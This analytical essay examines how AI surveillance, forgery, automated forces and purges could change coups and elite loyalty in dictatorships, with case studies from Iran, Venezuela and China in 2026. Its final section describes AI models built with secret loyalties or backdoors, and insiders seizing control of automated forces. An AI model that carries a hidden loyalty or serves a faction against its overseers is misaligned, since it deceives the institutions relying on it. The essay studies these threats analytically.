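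Some coup attempts are hard to explain with Singh's theory. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, objects that the soldiers who tried to overthrow Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, in 2016 took over the state broadcaster and still failed. Singh answers in WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that they had a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement and did not shut down CNN Türk until Erdoğan had spoken on it. Rabinowitz also mentions an attempt in Ghana in 1967 that collapsed when loyal mid-ranking officers arrested the plotters, and loyalty seems to explain that failure better than messaging does. The Soviet coup of August 1991 is better evidence for Singh, because it failed even though the top commanders supported it. One difficulty with the theory is that it is easy to find fault with the plotters' message after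 a coup has failed.

### What AI could do to plotters

Surveillance would make it harder for one officer to sound out another. Suppose the first officer in the table is 90% sure that the second would join him, but has to send a message to arrange it. Sending the message is worth 4.4 to him if nobody intercepts it, and −10 if the ruler's software catches it. He will keep quiet if the chance of interception is more than one in six. Even a system that missed four out of five messages would therefore stop two officers who both wanted to act.

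The ruler might also learn what the insiders don't know about each other. Software that read ministers' messages might show him that most of them wanted him gone, while each minister might still believe that few others did. The ruler would do best to remove a few of them quietly, because if he publicly purged twenty, the rest would learn how many of their colleagues had wanted him gone.

Control of the telephone network could help a ruler in a similar way. He might use AI to sort the traffic, cutting off the units he distrusts and leaving the loyal ones connected. Switching everything off is riskier, because a ruler facing a coup needs his own commanders to hear him. Everybody would also notice the shutdown at once, and officers may take it as a sign that he is in trouble. Frantz and colleagues cite Iran's internet shutdown in November 2019 as a success, but that was during protests, not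 a coup.

A forged video of a general could also start a real coup if enough officers believed it for a few hours. Singh argues that a general who shows his face on television is believable because he would take that risk only if he expected to win. A forged video can show the same appearance without the general having taken that risk.

Forgery would work less well once officers expected it. Suppose an officer will join a coup only if he thinks there is at least a 75% chance that it has wide support, and he starts at 50%. If a famous general appears on television in 90% of well-supported coups and 10% of weak ones, seeing the general raises the officer's estimate to 90%, and he joins. If forgery let half of the weak coups show a famous general, the same broadcast would raise his estimate only to 64%, and he would stay loyal.

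The same distrust would hurt a ruler who had to prove that he was alive and in command. Ali Bongo, then the president of Gabon, had a stroke in late 2018 and disappeared from view. When the government released a video of him giving a New Year speech, some of his opponents called it a fake, though nobody has shown that it was. A week later, a few junior officers who said the speech had deepened their doubts about him seized the state radio station. Their coup failed within hours.

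Commanders could protect themselves by meeting in person or by accepting only digitally signed orders, though whoever controlled the signatures could then issue orders in the regime's name.

### Why the same shock breaks some coalitions and not others

A shock can lead insiders to act together without a conspiracy, because they all see it. If the state cannot pay salaries, every official knows that the others are wondering whether to stay. A lost war shows the whole army that the ruler's judgement is dangerous. Mass protests may force every commander in the capital to obey or refuse on the same day.

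Geddes argues that the effect depends on who is in the coalition. Her data cover 163 authoritarian regimes that lasted at least three years, and she sorts them by whether military officers, a party or one person controlled access to office.

Most officers, in her account, care more about keeping the army united than about governing. She gives the following payoffs for a majority faction that would rather stay in barracks and a minority that wants to rule:

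| | Minority intervenes | Minority stays in barracks |
|---|---|---|
| Majority intervenes | 4, 5 | 0, −10 |
| Majority stays in barracks | 3, −20 | 5, 4 |

Each faction in a military government would much rather go along with the other than act without it. If a crisis divides them badly, most officers will therefore choose to return to barracks together, where they keep their careers and often get a bigger budget from nervous civilians.

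Party officials have no comparable alternative to office. When both factions of a ruling party hold office, Geddes assigns the leader's faction a payoff of 10 and its rival 8. If the leader's faction expels the rival, it gets 9 and the rival gets 3, and if both lose office, they get nothing. She compares this to a stag hunt, in which the hunters catch the animal only if they all cooperate. Her payoffs make the party even more stable than that, because each faction does better in office whatever the other does. Ordinary members can stay out of a leadership struggle and wait to see who wins.

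In a personalist regime, the clique around the ruler may gain by pushing members out, since fewer people then share the money. Those pushed out can face poverty, exile, prison or assassination. The remaining members have strong reasons to stay loyal while the ruler can pay them.

| Who controls office | Usual response to trouble | Change in income per person in the year before the regime fell | How such regimes tend to end |
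|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | Split | +0.4% | Negotiated return to barracks |
| One ruler | Close ranks | −0.5% | Coup or other violent overthrow |
| A party | Bring critics in | about −4% | Outside shock |

The figure for parties rests on fewer than 20 regimes, so a few disasters may account for much of it. It still suggests that parties can survive economic trouble that would bring down a junta. *Military Rule* (2014), a later review by Geddes and colleagues, adds that insurgents, popular uprisings or invaders remove military strongmen more often than they remove military regimes.

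Military defeat also splits some ruling coalitions and not others. After Argentina's junta lost the Falklands war in 1982, General Leopoldo Galtieri's colleagues removed him within days, and the army handed power to an elected government the next year. Saddam Hussein suffered a far worse defeat in 1991 and faced uprisings across much of Iraq, but the people around him held together and his best troops crushed the rebels.

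If AI lets a ruler bypass his party and his senior officers, the coalition will become more like Saddam's. By Geddes's argument, it should then split less often in ordinary times. She argues that personalist coalitions break up when the ruler cannot pay soldiers and public employees, and automation could delay this by reducing the number of people he has to pay.

### Fear of the public as a bond

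Fear, like money, can hold insiders together. In *Ordering Power* (2010), the political scientist Dan Slater argues that elites in Southeast Asia accepted strong authoritarian states when they feared the population, a bargain he calls a protection pact. After deadly riots in Kuala Lumpur in 1969, wealthy and middle-class Malaysians supported a more powerful state because they wanted protection from more violence. In the Philippines, elites thought they could manage rural rebellion. Ferdinand Marcos had to buy their support, and many deserted him in the 1980s.

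Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argue in *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022) that radical revolutionary governments provoke wars at home and abroad, and that those that survive end up with a close-knit elite, a loyal army and few organised rivals. In earlier work, the two argued that jobs and money alone do not keep a party together in a crisis, because insiders leave when they expect these benefits to end.

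Shared fear changes the payoffs in the two-officer table. If a split at the top would bring to power people who might kill both officers, even a successful coup is worth less to them. But it is hard to tell how much fear unites revolutionary governments. Those that lost their wars disappeared, so the ones scholars can study may have been unusually united from the start.

### What happens when surveillance quiets the public

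There is fairly good evidence that digital tools help control the public. Frantz and colleagues found less protest where dictatorships used more digital repression, and Chinese police who bought facial recognition seem to have reduced unrest. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu asks what a government does with the better information these tools provide.

Xu divides opponents into radicals, who are likely to organise protests, and moderates, who might join them. A government with too little information to tell the two apart spends money on welfare and other benefits for everybody, which keeps the moderates at home and isolates the radicals. With better information, it can arrest the radicals instead.

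Suppose, with invented numbers, that a county has ten radicals and 990 moderates. Benefits cost 1 per person, or 1,000 in all, and detaining somebody costs 20. If the police know who the ten radicals are, arresting them costs 200. If the police have to detain 60 people to be sure of catching all ten, the arrests cost 1,200 and benefits are cheaper. The government switches to arrests once the police can catch all ten by detaining fewer than 50 people.

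To test this, Xu used the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police surveillance system that began with population databases, identity tracking and internet monitoring. Counties completed the system at different times, so Xu could compare changes in counties that had it with changes in those that didn't. Counties with the system spent more on public security and had more political prisoners. They spent less on welfare and agriculture and provided fewer other public goods. These results held up under several methods meant to account for the possibility that police might have installed the system first where they expected trouble. Much of the system Xu studied consisted of databases and cameras, with facial recognition and AI added later.

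The theory covers stable dictatorships without large resource income, and it concerns the public rather than the elites. But it also implies that a system that prevents mass unrest could weaken elite support for the ruler, if generals and business owners support him partly because they fear that unrest.

James Hollyer, Peter Rosendorff and James Vreeland give a more direct reason for a ruler to want a restless public. In *Information, Democracy, and Autocracy* (2018), they ask why some dictators publish economic statistics, even though people who see bad figures learn that others have cause for anger too. They find that disclosure makes protest more likely in autocracies, and argue that a ruler may accept this because insiders who fear an uprising are less willing to risk a coup. Their evidence about protest is stronger than their evidence about what rulers intend.

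Suppose an insider receives benefits worth 4 under the present ruler and would receive 6 after a successful coup, but nothing if the public used the turmoil to overthrow the whole regime. If a coup carries a 50% risk of such an overthrow, its expected value is 3, so he stays loyal. If AI surveillance cuts the risk to 10%, the expected value rises to 5.4, and he does better by backing the coup.

Protests have also given insiders a chance to desert, as Ceaușescu's army did in 1989. Whether insiders stay loyal probably depends on how immediate the danger is. A general who worries about what the public might do next year has reason to support the ruler, but once a crowd is outside the palace, he has to consider whether the ruler is about to fall. Martínez Pérez found that ruling parties became more united where AI surveillance spread. That counts against the idea that a quiet public makes the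 coalition less united, unless frightened insiders were only pretending to agree.

A ruler would ideally prevent protests while keeping his generals worried about unrest. If he alone had access to the surveillance data, he could show them alarming reports about the public mood that they would find hard to check. But after ten years without protests, they might stop believing him.

### Heirs, deaths and rulers who want to go on ruling

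A ruler's death is a shock that insiders can anticipate. If he names an heir, they know whom to support when he dies. That reassures them but endangers the ruler, because they can also support the heir against him while he is alive. The heir also gains if the ruler dies early. If the ruler names nobody, each faction has to prepare for a fight, and one may attack first.

Gordon Tullock argued that inheritance by the eldest son reduces this danger because the son is usually young enough to wait for the throne. Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell (2014) studied 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800 and found that rivals deposed fewer of them where the eldest son inherited. Few modern dictators can rely on such a rule, although power has passed from father to son in Syria and North Korea.

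Most regimes survive the ruler's death at first. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz reported in *When Dictators Die* (2016) that 79 dictators died in office between 1946 and 2014, and that the regime continued in 92% of cases. But of the 51 personalist regimes in Geddes's data, only four lasted more than a short time after the ruler died or lost office. Both results can be right, since Geddes includes rulers who lost office while alive, leaves out party and military regimes, and looks at survival over a longer period.

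Geddes suggests that personalist rulers leave weak successors because they have got rid of everyone able and ambitious. António Salazar of Portugal is one of her four exceptions. He was incapacitated for the last two years of his life, and his successor, Marcello Caetano, governed under his protection during that time. Caetano held power for six years in total. A ruler with good AI advisers would need able subordinates even less, though a weak heir could use the same advisers.

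Even a carefully chosen heir may undo the ruler's work. Spain's dictator Francisco Franco picked Juan Carlos to preserve his system. After Franco died in 1975, the new king helped to dismantle it, and in 1981 he stopped the officers who wanted to restore it.

AI might offer a ruler a more obedient successor. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that sufficiently advanced AI could keep pursuing one set of aims for at least millions of years. The ruler's aims would first have to be preserved. A digital system could store a detailed model of what he wanted and consult it about new questions, which would leave less open to interpretation than paper records do. Keeping many identical copies in different places would let the system detect and repair errors. AI systems loyal to those aims would then run the regime's institutions,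 and each new generation of systems would have to pass a check against the stored originals. Finally, the institutions would need enough power to defeat every opponent, at home or abroad.

Such technology would make it possible for a dictator's machines to keep obeying his instructions after his death, though this is not a prediction that a dictator will use it that way. The arrangement could appeal to a ruler immediately, because no heir would gain from killing him if the machines still followed his instructions.

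Using AI to carry out a dictator's wishes after his death could fail in several ways. Nobody yet knows how to make an AI system pursue a given aim reliably. A stored model of the ruler might answer new questions in ways he would have hated, and he could not correct it. The country would also have to survive competition from others, some of which might have better technology and be less bound by a dead ruler's instructions.

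For an AI system to rule in a dead dictator's name, the insiders would have to go along with it. When he died, each minister and general would wonder whether the others would obey the system. If people still commanded most of the army, a broadcast by a few well-known generals might be enough to end the arrangement. It would be hard to stop only if machines already controlled the army.

### Iran and Venezuela in 2026

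Two ruling coalitions lost their leader to a foreign attack in early 2026, and neither fell apart.

In January, Iran's security forces killed thousands of people while putting down nationwide protests, and the government cut off the internet. Then, during a war with Israel and the United States, an Israeli strike killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Within days the Assembly of Experts, a council of clerics, appointed his son Mojtaba to succeed him. Parchizadeh (2026), in *Iran after Khamenei*, attributes the speed of the succession to decades of planning for such an attack. He also thinks power is moving from the clergy to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a force that has grown far beyond its military role.

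Beni Sabti, an Iranian-born Israeli researcher, argued in March in The Media Line's *‘In the Short Term, They Will Be More Dangerous’* that the outcome depended on whether the Guards stayed united, and he thought splits might appear within weeks. The open quarrel that followed was mostly between political camps. By July, hardliners were accusing leading civilians of a "soft coup", according to Gulf News' *Iran’s fractious power struggle*. The article also cites the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, which pointed to signs that a special committee had made key decisions on talks with the United States without the new leader's direct input.

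Sohrabi (2026), in Iran International's *Who speaks for Iran*, describes a coalition whose members disagree more about tactics than about survival. Levitsky and Way would expect this of a regime that came out of a revolution and a long war. All the factions have reason to fear both the public and foreign enemies, but this shared fear may not keep everyone in the coalition. Al Nuaimi (2026), in *Iran’s next opposition will come from inside its shrinking regime*, argues that the Guards are redefining who belongs to the inner circle, and expects the people they exclude to become the next opposition.

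Mojtaba Khamenei's absence makes the coalition harder to assess. In August, Israeli officials told Perry that Khamenei was badly wounded and had not appeared in public (*Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession*, 2026). Their government is at war with him, so this is weak evidence about his health. But a leader whom few people can see is in much the same position as Ali Bongo was, because a rival could forge his orders and officers could doubt real ones.

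In Venezuela, American forces seized Maduro on 3 January and took him to New York. He had divided power among civilian and military figures who did not always get on (WTOP News, *Maduro está preso en Nueva York*, 2026). His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over, but two ministers might have moved against her. Diosdado Cabello, the interior minister, had close ties to the security services and armed gangs, and Vladimir Padrino López, the defence minister, led the army.

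Cabello and Padrino both publicly called for unity. Acento's *El interinato de Delcy Rodríguez* quotes one analyst who thought the coalition could survive only by staying united. The two men also had nowhere safe to go. The United States was offering $25 million for Cabello's capture and $15 million for Padrino's, and American officials warned Cabello not to turn his forces on the opposition.

Rodríguez used the time to replace people. Within two weeks she had put General Gustavo González López in charge of the presidential guard (El Financiero, *Delcy Rodríguez toma el mando*, 2026) and military counterintelligence. Three sources told Reuters that the second appointment was meant to counter Cabello, and another said she knew she could not survive without American consent (Reuters, in KSL's *Venezuela's new leader, facing internal division, moves to tighten her grip*). By June, Padrino was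 out, as were Maduro's aide-de-camp and a daughter of his predecessor, Hugo Chávez (Semana, *Delcy Rodríguez sigue con la limpieza en Venezuela*, 2026). Fermín's *A seis meses de la extracción* (2026) counts more than 50 new appointments in six months.

The public stayed quiet. Azuaje Reverón (2026) observes in the left-wing commentary *An inverse transition* that Rodríguez's restructuring of the state met almost no opposition in Venezuela. If fear of the public had kept rivals together, this might have encouraged them to act. Apparently they did not, and the simplest explanation is American backing for Rodríguez. Every insider could see which side the strongest outside power would take, and knew that the others could see it too.

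There is no good public evidence that AI kept either coalition together. Iran's government used gunmen and an internet shutdown against protesters, and the Guards' influence rests on a large human organisation. Venezuela's government has used automation for propaganda. *Perceived Popularity and Online Political Dissent* (Morales, 2019) describes how, in October 2013, Twitter closed thousands of automated accounts that were retweeting Maduro. But when Rodríguez needed protection from her colleagues in 2026, she started by choosing a general she trusted.

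## Purges and pre-emptive coups while AI control is being built

Insiders who dislike a ruler often stay loyal because they doubt their colleagues would join a coup. They have more reason to risk one if they expect to lose their power soon. A general who learns that machines will replace his division in two years could still use it in a coup before then.

The ruler could promise to look after the general once the machines arrive, but both men know that the general would then have no way to enforce the promise. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell worked out the logic of this commitment problem in studies of war. A country that expects to become much weaker than its rival may attack now, even though both countries would do better with a peaceful deal.

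### When no offer can prevent a coup

Suppose a coup succeeds with probability p0 if the elites attempt it now and p1 if they wait until the next period. An attempt lowers their payoff by c, and they gain nothing if it fails. Holding power permanently is worth 1, so with a discount factor of d, one period of power is worth 1 − d.

A coup now is worth:

p0 − c

If the elites stay loyal, the ruler can give them at most everything the state earns this period. From the next period on, he will pay them only enough to deter a coup at their new, lower strength. Staying loyal is therefore worth at most:

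(1 − d) + d(p1 − c)

No offer can prevent a coup if the first amount is larger than the second, which simplifies to:

p0 − d·p1 > (1 − d)(1 + c)

When d is 0.9 and c is 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.105. The table compares a ruler who replaces his elites' forces in one step with one who does it in ten equal steps.

| Deployment | Chance of success now | Chance next period | p0 − d·p1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
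| All in one step | 50% | 5% | 0.455 | Coup |
| First of ten steps | 50% | 45.5% | 0.0905 | No coup |
| Last of ten steps | 9.5% | 5% | 0.05 | No coup |

Both rulers end up equally secure if they finish building AI control, but only the one who builds it gradually can buy off his elites in the meantime. Before the project starts, he has to give them 45% of the state's income in each period. In the project's first period, this rises to 85.5% to compensate them for the power they are about to lose. The share falls back to 45% by the tenth period, after which he can stop paying them.

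Small steps prevent a coup only if each one takes long enough. If a period is a year, the gradual plan takes ten years. A ruler who took the same ten steps in ten months would provoke a coup, because one month's income could not make up for what the elites lost in that month. At the same yearly discount rate, the left-hand side would be about 0.049, well above the limit of 0.009.

A pre-emptive coup also requires the elites to notice what is happening. Suppose they think the new system might cut a coup's chance of success from 50% to 5% in one step, but might also fail and change nothing. They will strike if they think it has more than about a 14% chance of working. A ruler could therefore provoke a coup by boasting about a prototype that barely works, but might avoid one by building a good system in secret.

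AI could make such a shift faster and harder to see. A presidential guard takes months to recruit and train, and De Bruin found that coup attempts become more likely in the year after a ruler creates a rival unit. If an army already used thousands of armed machines, a ruler might be able to change whose orders they followed by updating their software overnight. Officers who knew this was possible might want to act long before they had proof that he was planning it.

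In the model, the elites act as a single person. Real officers have to find each other and agree on a plan, which lowers their chance of success. If that chance started below 15%, the ruler in this example could cut it to 5% in one step without provoking a coup.

### Why rulers purge when they are safe

*Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth 2016) argues that rulers purge their officers when they least fear a coup, because a purge can provoke one. In Uganda, President Milton Obote tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, who overthrew him in 1971. In 1998 the president of Guinea-Bissau dismissed his chief of staff, Ansumane Mané, who promptly rebelled. After Sharif dismissed Musharraf as Pakistan's army chief, Musharraf's supporters ignored his replacement and seized the main state buildings within 17 hours.

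In Sudduth's model, a purge takes time to weaken the elites because dismissed officers keep their followers for a while. Suppose a coup has a 20% chance of success now but would have a 50% chance later if the ruler did nothing. He can purge just enough officers to keep the later chance at 20%. The elites then gain nothing by striking early, so they accept the purge. If their chance is already 50% and they don't expect it to rise, any purge would leave them worse off later, so they would respond to one by striking at once.

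With automation, a general's power could depend on access to a computer system. The ruler could then dismiss him and cancel his access in the same minute, leaving his supporters no time to act. Purges would be safer for the ruler once such a system was running, so officers have another reason to stop it from being finished.

Sudduth tested the argument on 438 leaders of 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003, using news reports to find out when they dismissed or demoted officers. As the argument predicts, leaders who had recently taken power in a coup were more likely to purge. Sudduth attributes this to few officers being willing to challenge a new ruler right after helping to install him. But such a ruler also inherits his predecessor's officers and may want to replace them however safe he feels. An older study by John Londregan and Keith Poole found that one successful coup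 makes another more likely for up to six years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that new coup leaders are safe.

Rulers are also selective about whom they purge. Goldring and Matthews (2023), in *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, studied 289 members of 32 ruling bodies between 1948 and 2000, all in regimes that began with a coup. Rulers were more likely to purge civilians than commanders of soldiers or police. Among the commanders, those who had helped lead the original coup were at greater risk than the rest.

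Iraq after the coup of July 1968 shows why former plotters are at risk. Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr became president, and two generals who had plotted with him became ministers of defence and the interior. Saddam Hussein persuaded al-Bakr that the defence minister, Hardan al-Tikriti, was planning another coup. Al-Bakr dismissed him and sent him into exile, where an assassin killed him. A year later al-Bakr sent the interior minister abroad as an ambassador.

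Goldring and Matthews argue that rulers usually spare commanders because they need them against protesters and foreign enemies. If machines could deal with both threats, rulers would have little reason to keep commanders who knew how to organise a coup.

### What a failed coup costs the elites

A failed pre-emptive coup may speed up the change the plotters wanted to stop. *The Rush To Personalize*, by Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, studied dictatorships in 114 countries between 1946 and 2010 and found that rulers often took much more power for themselves soon after surviving a coup attempt. A failed coup shows the ruler who is disloyal and gives him a reason to act that other insiders find hard to oppose. It may also convince those insiders that he is stronger than they thought.

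Muammar Qaddafi seemed to be losing power in Libya in the early 1970s. He ruled through a council of 12 officers, and gave up the post of prime minister in 1972 and his remaining administrative duties in 1974. In 1975 several members of the council and other officers attempted a coup. After it failed, Qaddafi cut the council to five members, then abolished it in 1977. He also began to put members of his tribe, and later his family, into sensitive army and security posts.

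Timoneda and his co-authors compared countries that had a failed coup with combinations of similar countries that did not. They found that rulers' personal power rose after failed coups but not after failed assassinations or the start of civil wars, so not every threat to a ruler has this effect. But the failed coups may not have caused the rise. Officers may attempt a coup because they see that a ruler is about to take more power, and he might have taken it anyway.

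Clayton Thyne and Jonathan Powell argued in 2016 that a failed coup can instead lead a frightened ruler to share power to prevent another attempt. Timoneda and colleagues reply that sharing power gives insiders more means to organise against him. They also cite a later review of African cases, which suggests that some of the apparent moves towards democracy were errors in the data.

If failed coups usually lead to more personal rule, even insiders who take no part in a coup have reason to fear its failure. A failed coup meant to stop the building of an automated force would give the ruler a strong argument for finishing the force quickly, and would remove some of the officers most likely to object.

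### China's military purge, 2023 to 2026

Xi Jinping has removed most of China's high command without using automated forces. In 2022 the Central Military Commission, the party body in charge of the armed forces, consisted of Xi, as chairman, and six generals. By late October 2026 only one of the six, Zhang Shengmin, was still a member.

The Rio Times' *China’s Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026) gives most of the dates for the other five.

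| General | Post | How he fell |
|---|---|---|
| Li Shangfu | Defence minister | Out of sight from August 2023; expulsion from the party in June 2024 |
| Miao Hua | Head of political work | Suspension in November 2024; expulsion in October 2025 |
| He Weidong | Vice-chairman of the commission | Expulsion in October 2025 |
| Zhang Youxia | Senior vice-chairman | Investigation from January 2026; expulsion in September |
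| Liu Zhenli | Chief of the joint staff | Investigation from January 2026; expulsion in September |

In May 2026 a military court convicted Li and his predecessor, Wei Fenghe, of bribery and gave them suspended death sentences, which often become life imprisonment, according to NPR's *China gives suspended death sentences to 2 ex-defense ministers* (2026). Zhang Youxia's fall was more surprising because his father was a close friend of Xi's father, and outside observers had long considered Zhang to be Xi's closest ally in the army.

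The purge also reached far below the commission. CSIS (2026), an American think tank, lists 101 generals and lieutenant generals whom Xi had purged or may have purged between 2022 and 20 February 2026. Only 36 of these cases were official (Small Wars Journal). CSIS inferred others from officers' absences, so the true number could be lower. According to RNA Media's account of the data, 62 of the officers lost their posts or disappeared in 2025.

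In October 2026 the party's Central Committee confirmed 33 expulsions, 16 of them of military officers, according to the official communiqué, Xinhua's *中国共产党第二十届中央委员会第五次全体会议公报* (2026). ANI's *Displeased by spotty obedience, Xi continues culling party leaders* (2026) reports that only two of the 44 officers who became full members of the committee in 2022 still had their seats. They were Zhang Shengmin and the defence minister, Dong Jun, who has never joined the Central Military Commission.

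The official charges combine corruption with disloyalty. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reports that the two men formed "self-serving cliques", were disloyal to the party, and took huge bribes to help others win promotion. The army's newspaper accused them of undermining the party's absolute leadership over the military. Earlier cases were more narrowly about money, including equipment purchases for the Rocket Force, which controls most of China's missiles.

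Foreign analysts disagree about what the purge shows about Xi's position. James Char, a Singapore-based scholar quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026), thinks Xi is now in a stronger position because he has removed Zhang Youxia, Miao Hua and their protégés. Sudduth's argument supports this view, since a ruler who feared that his generals could strike back would have been more cautious.

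Head Topics' *中共軍トップ5人が粛清、指導体制麻痺で空席が相次ぐ* instead describes signs of trouble. Mao Zedong and Deng Xiaoping also purged powerful officers but quickly replaced them. Xi had left the army's top political post empty for about two years and had not inspected a single military unit in 2026. Those who fell include Zhong Shaojun, who had worked for Xi since the 2000s. In a January speech, Xi complained that officials ignored some of his orders or carried them out wrongly, according to ABC Color's *China eleva al Politburó al único militar que permanece junto a Xi* (2026).

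The official explanation is that Xi is cleaning up a corrupt army. Tian Shichen, a former defence ministry official who now runs a Chinese think tank, told the newspaper that removing corrupt officers makes the army stronger. The corruption may well be real and still matter politically, because a general who sells promotions gains officers who owe their careers to him instead of to Xi.

It's unclear from the evidence which motive mattered most. According to NPR, outsiders don't know whether the two former defence ministers had any political quarrel with Xi. Xi may also be powerful enough to remove any general but too insecure to trust the replacement.

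No public evidence suggests that the generals tried to resist by force, though the government would probably hide a failed plot. Xi never publicly removed more than two of the commission's six generals at once, and the purge as a whole grew much larger in 2025, after its first targets were gone. This resembles the gradual plan in the model, where a ruler can take bigger steps as the elites get weaker. But investigators may have followed each case to the next without any such plan.

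Xi did all this with inspectors, military courts and party meetings. Inspectors may have used software to search records, but there is no public evidence that AI exposed any of these generals. A ruler therefore doesn't need AI to escape the control of his senior officers, at least if he already has a strong, obedient party organisation.

After a purge, the army still needs people to do the jobs of the officers it lost. Analysts told The Straits Times that dozens of less senior officers have moved into key posts, while five seats on the commission remain empty. Zhang Youxia was the most senior officer with combat experience, which he gained in the 1979 border war with Vietnam. In CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, the political scientist M. Taylor Fravel calls the commission "organizationally decapitated" and points out that Zhang Shengmin built his career in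 discipline and personnel rather than military operations.

In October, Zhang Shengmin became the first person since 1994 to join the Politburo between party congresses, according to Mint's *Who is Zhang Shengmin?*. He is now Xi's only deputy on the Central Military Commission, and because he led the military's anti-corruption investigations, he knows a great deal about other officers' misconduct. Earlier rulers had reason to fear security chiefs in that position.

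After a purge, a ruler with automated forces would not have to give every vacant command to another ambitious officer. A recently purged army is also a good place to introduce such forces, because its new commanders have had little time to build a following. Nobody has shown that Xi carried out the purge to make way for automated forces.

### What elites can do short of a coup

Officers who see automation coming can try to slow it down, because the army has to write the specifications, run the trials and accept the machines into service. An officer who asks for another year of tests takes far less risk than one who plots a coup, and he can often point to real faults. Delay may also suit the ruler, because a slower project is less likely to provoke a coup.

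But officials who buy weapons are easy to remove if they take bribes, as many do. The Rocket Force's procurement officials were among the first targets of China's purge, and eight of the civilians whom the Central Committee punished in October 2026 came from state-owned arms companies. A ruler who wanted to remove officials for blocking his machines could probably do it on corruption charges alone.

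Elites can also insist on sharing control of the new force. In the model, this prevents a coup only if it leaves them with nearly all the power they had before. If their chance of removing the ruler starts at 50% and changes in one step, it must not fall below about 44%. A system that left them with 20% would still provoke a coup. A rule requiring their joint approval of orders might be enough.

They would also have to stop the ruler from changing the rule later. They might want their own engineers to inspect every software update, and to keep some human units near the capital until they trusted the inspections. A ruler who accepted all this would get a more effective army but would be almost as easy to remove as before, so he would have little reason to agree unless he feared an immediate coup or a foreign enemy.

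Third, the elites can demand compensation in advance. A ruler who wants to replace them in one step can offer them all of this period's income, worth 0.1, but they need 0.45 to match the value of a coup. He would have to find the other 0.35, or three and a half periods' income, before he switched the system on. A ruler with large oil savings might manage this, but most others could not.

The money would also have to be somewhere the dictator could not take it back, such as a foreign bank, and the elites would need somewhere safe to spend it. Both depend on foreign governments, which can freeze accounts and arrest exiles. Cabello and Padrino in Venezuela, for example, could hardly have retired abroad while the United States was offering rewards for their capture.

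All three strategies work better if the elites stick together, so the ruler has a strong reason to divide them. For example, he could promise command of the drones to the air force and use its support to overrule the army. The air force's generals would have to ask whether he would still need them once the army had lost its power. Members of any ruling coalition face the same question before they help expel a colleague. The generals might still accept if they believed the drones would obey them rather than him.

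## The people, suppliers and machines a ruler would still depend on

If the generals fail to stop a ruler from automating the army, police and civil service, he can do without most of the soldiers and clerks who carried out his orders. But he still needs people to supply chips, run data centres, train AI models and guard passwords. Some of them could only shut the system down, while others could change what it does or hand it to a rival.

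### From chip to command

An order would depend on many people before any machine carried it out. The ruler or an aide would log in, perhaps with a password and a physical key. Software would check these and pass the order to an AI model, which would plan the operation and direct the machines. The model might run on chips in a distant data centre. Companies called integrators would have connected it to weapons, cameras and databases, and security staff would watch for intruders.

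| Who | What they could do | How hard they are to replace | Whether they could act together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Stop selling new chips | Very hard, because few companies make the most advanced ones | Yes, if the few governments that regulate them agree |
| Data-centre and power operators | Shut the system down within minutes | Technicians are fairly easy to replace, but power stations are not | Only if staff at several sites coordinate |
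| Model developers | Withhold updates, or change whom the model serves | Hard, if few teams can build one as good | Easily, because a small team may be enough |
| Integrators | Misdirect orders, or leave a hidden way in | Possible, but rebuilding the links takes time | Easily within one company |
| Security staff | Let an intruder in, or ignore one | Easy one at a time, hard all at once | Yes, because they work together and watch everybody else |
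| Holders of credentials | Refuse to pass on orders, or give their own | Easy, if the ruler can cancel their access | Yes, if they are few and know each other |

A chip embargo would weaken a ruler slowly. His existing chips would keep running for years, though his army would fall behind those of countries that could still buy new ones. Power engineers could shut down his data centre immediately by cutting its electricity, but backup generators might soon restart it. The engineers would gain little unless a rival was ready to use the outage, in which case an hour might be enough for a coup.

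Someone who can alter the model or issue orders in the ruler's name is more dangerous, because he could turn the army against the ruler. He may also need fewer accomplices than an officer does, because a programmer with the right access might be able to act alone.

The ruler could protect himself from outages by running copies of the system at several sites, but each extra site would add staff he had to trust and give intruders another way in. If he kept everything in one heavily guarded place instead, he would depend on the few engineers who knew how it worked. Because they would be hard to replace, he would have to pay them well to keep them loyal.

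### Secret loyalties and exclusive access

Forethought defines an AI system with a secret loyalty as one that appears to serve an institution, such as an army, while actually working for somebody else. A singular loyalty, by contrast, is open. A secretly loyal system would pursue its real master's interests flexibly, as a human spy does, even in situations nobody had planned for. A backdoor is more limited, because it makes a model misbehave only in a few situations chosen in advance.

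Forethought considers an executive at a leading AI company the person most likely to build a secret loyalty into an AI system, though a senior employee, an official or a foreign state might also do it. In April 2025 it judged that doing this to a prominent model without anyone noticing would be very difficult, because training a model to deceive people took a lot of technical work and the deception was easy to discover. But if AI systems did the research themselves, an executive could order them to build a secret loyalty into the next model without telling any employee. That model could help build the same loyalty into its successors, and an army might eventually buy one of them.

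Exclusive access means that a few people can use AI capabilities that everyone else lacks, such as in weapons design, hacking, persuasion or political strategy. One AI project might pull far ahead of the rest, or its leaders might keep the best systems for themselves. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report, sees a 40% chance that better software alone will bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. If that happens, a lead of a few months could be decisive. This is one researcher's forecast, and he thinks slower progress is more likely.

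Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, similarly warn in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that an AI company could accumulate power undetected by using its most advanced model internally. A company can use the model before anyone outside has access to it, and outsiders know little about what the staff do with it.

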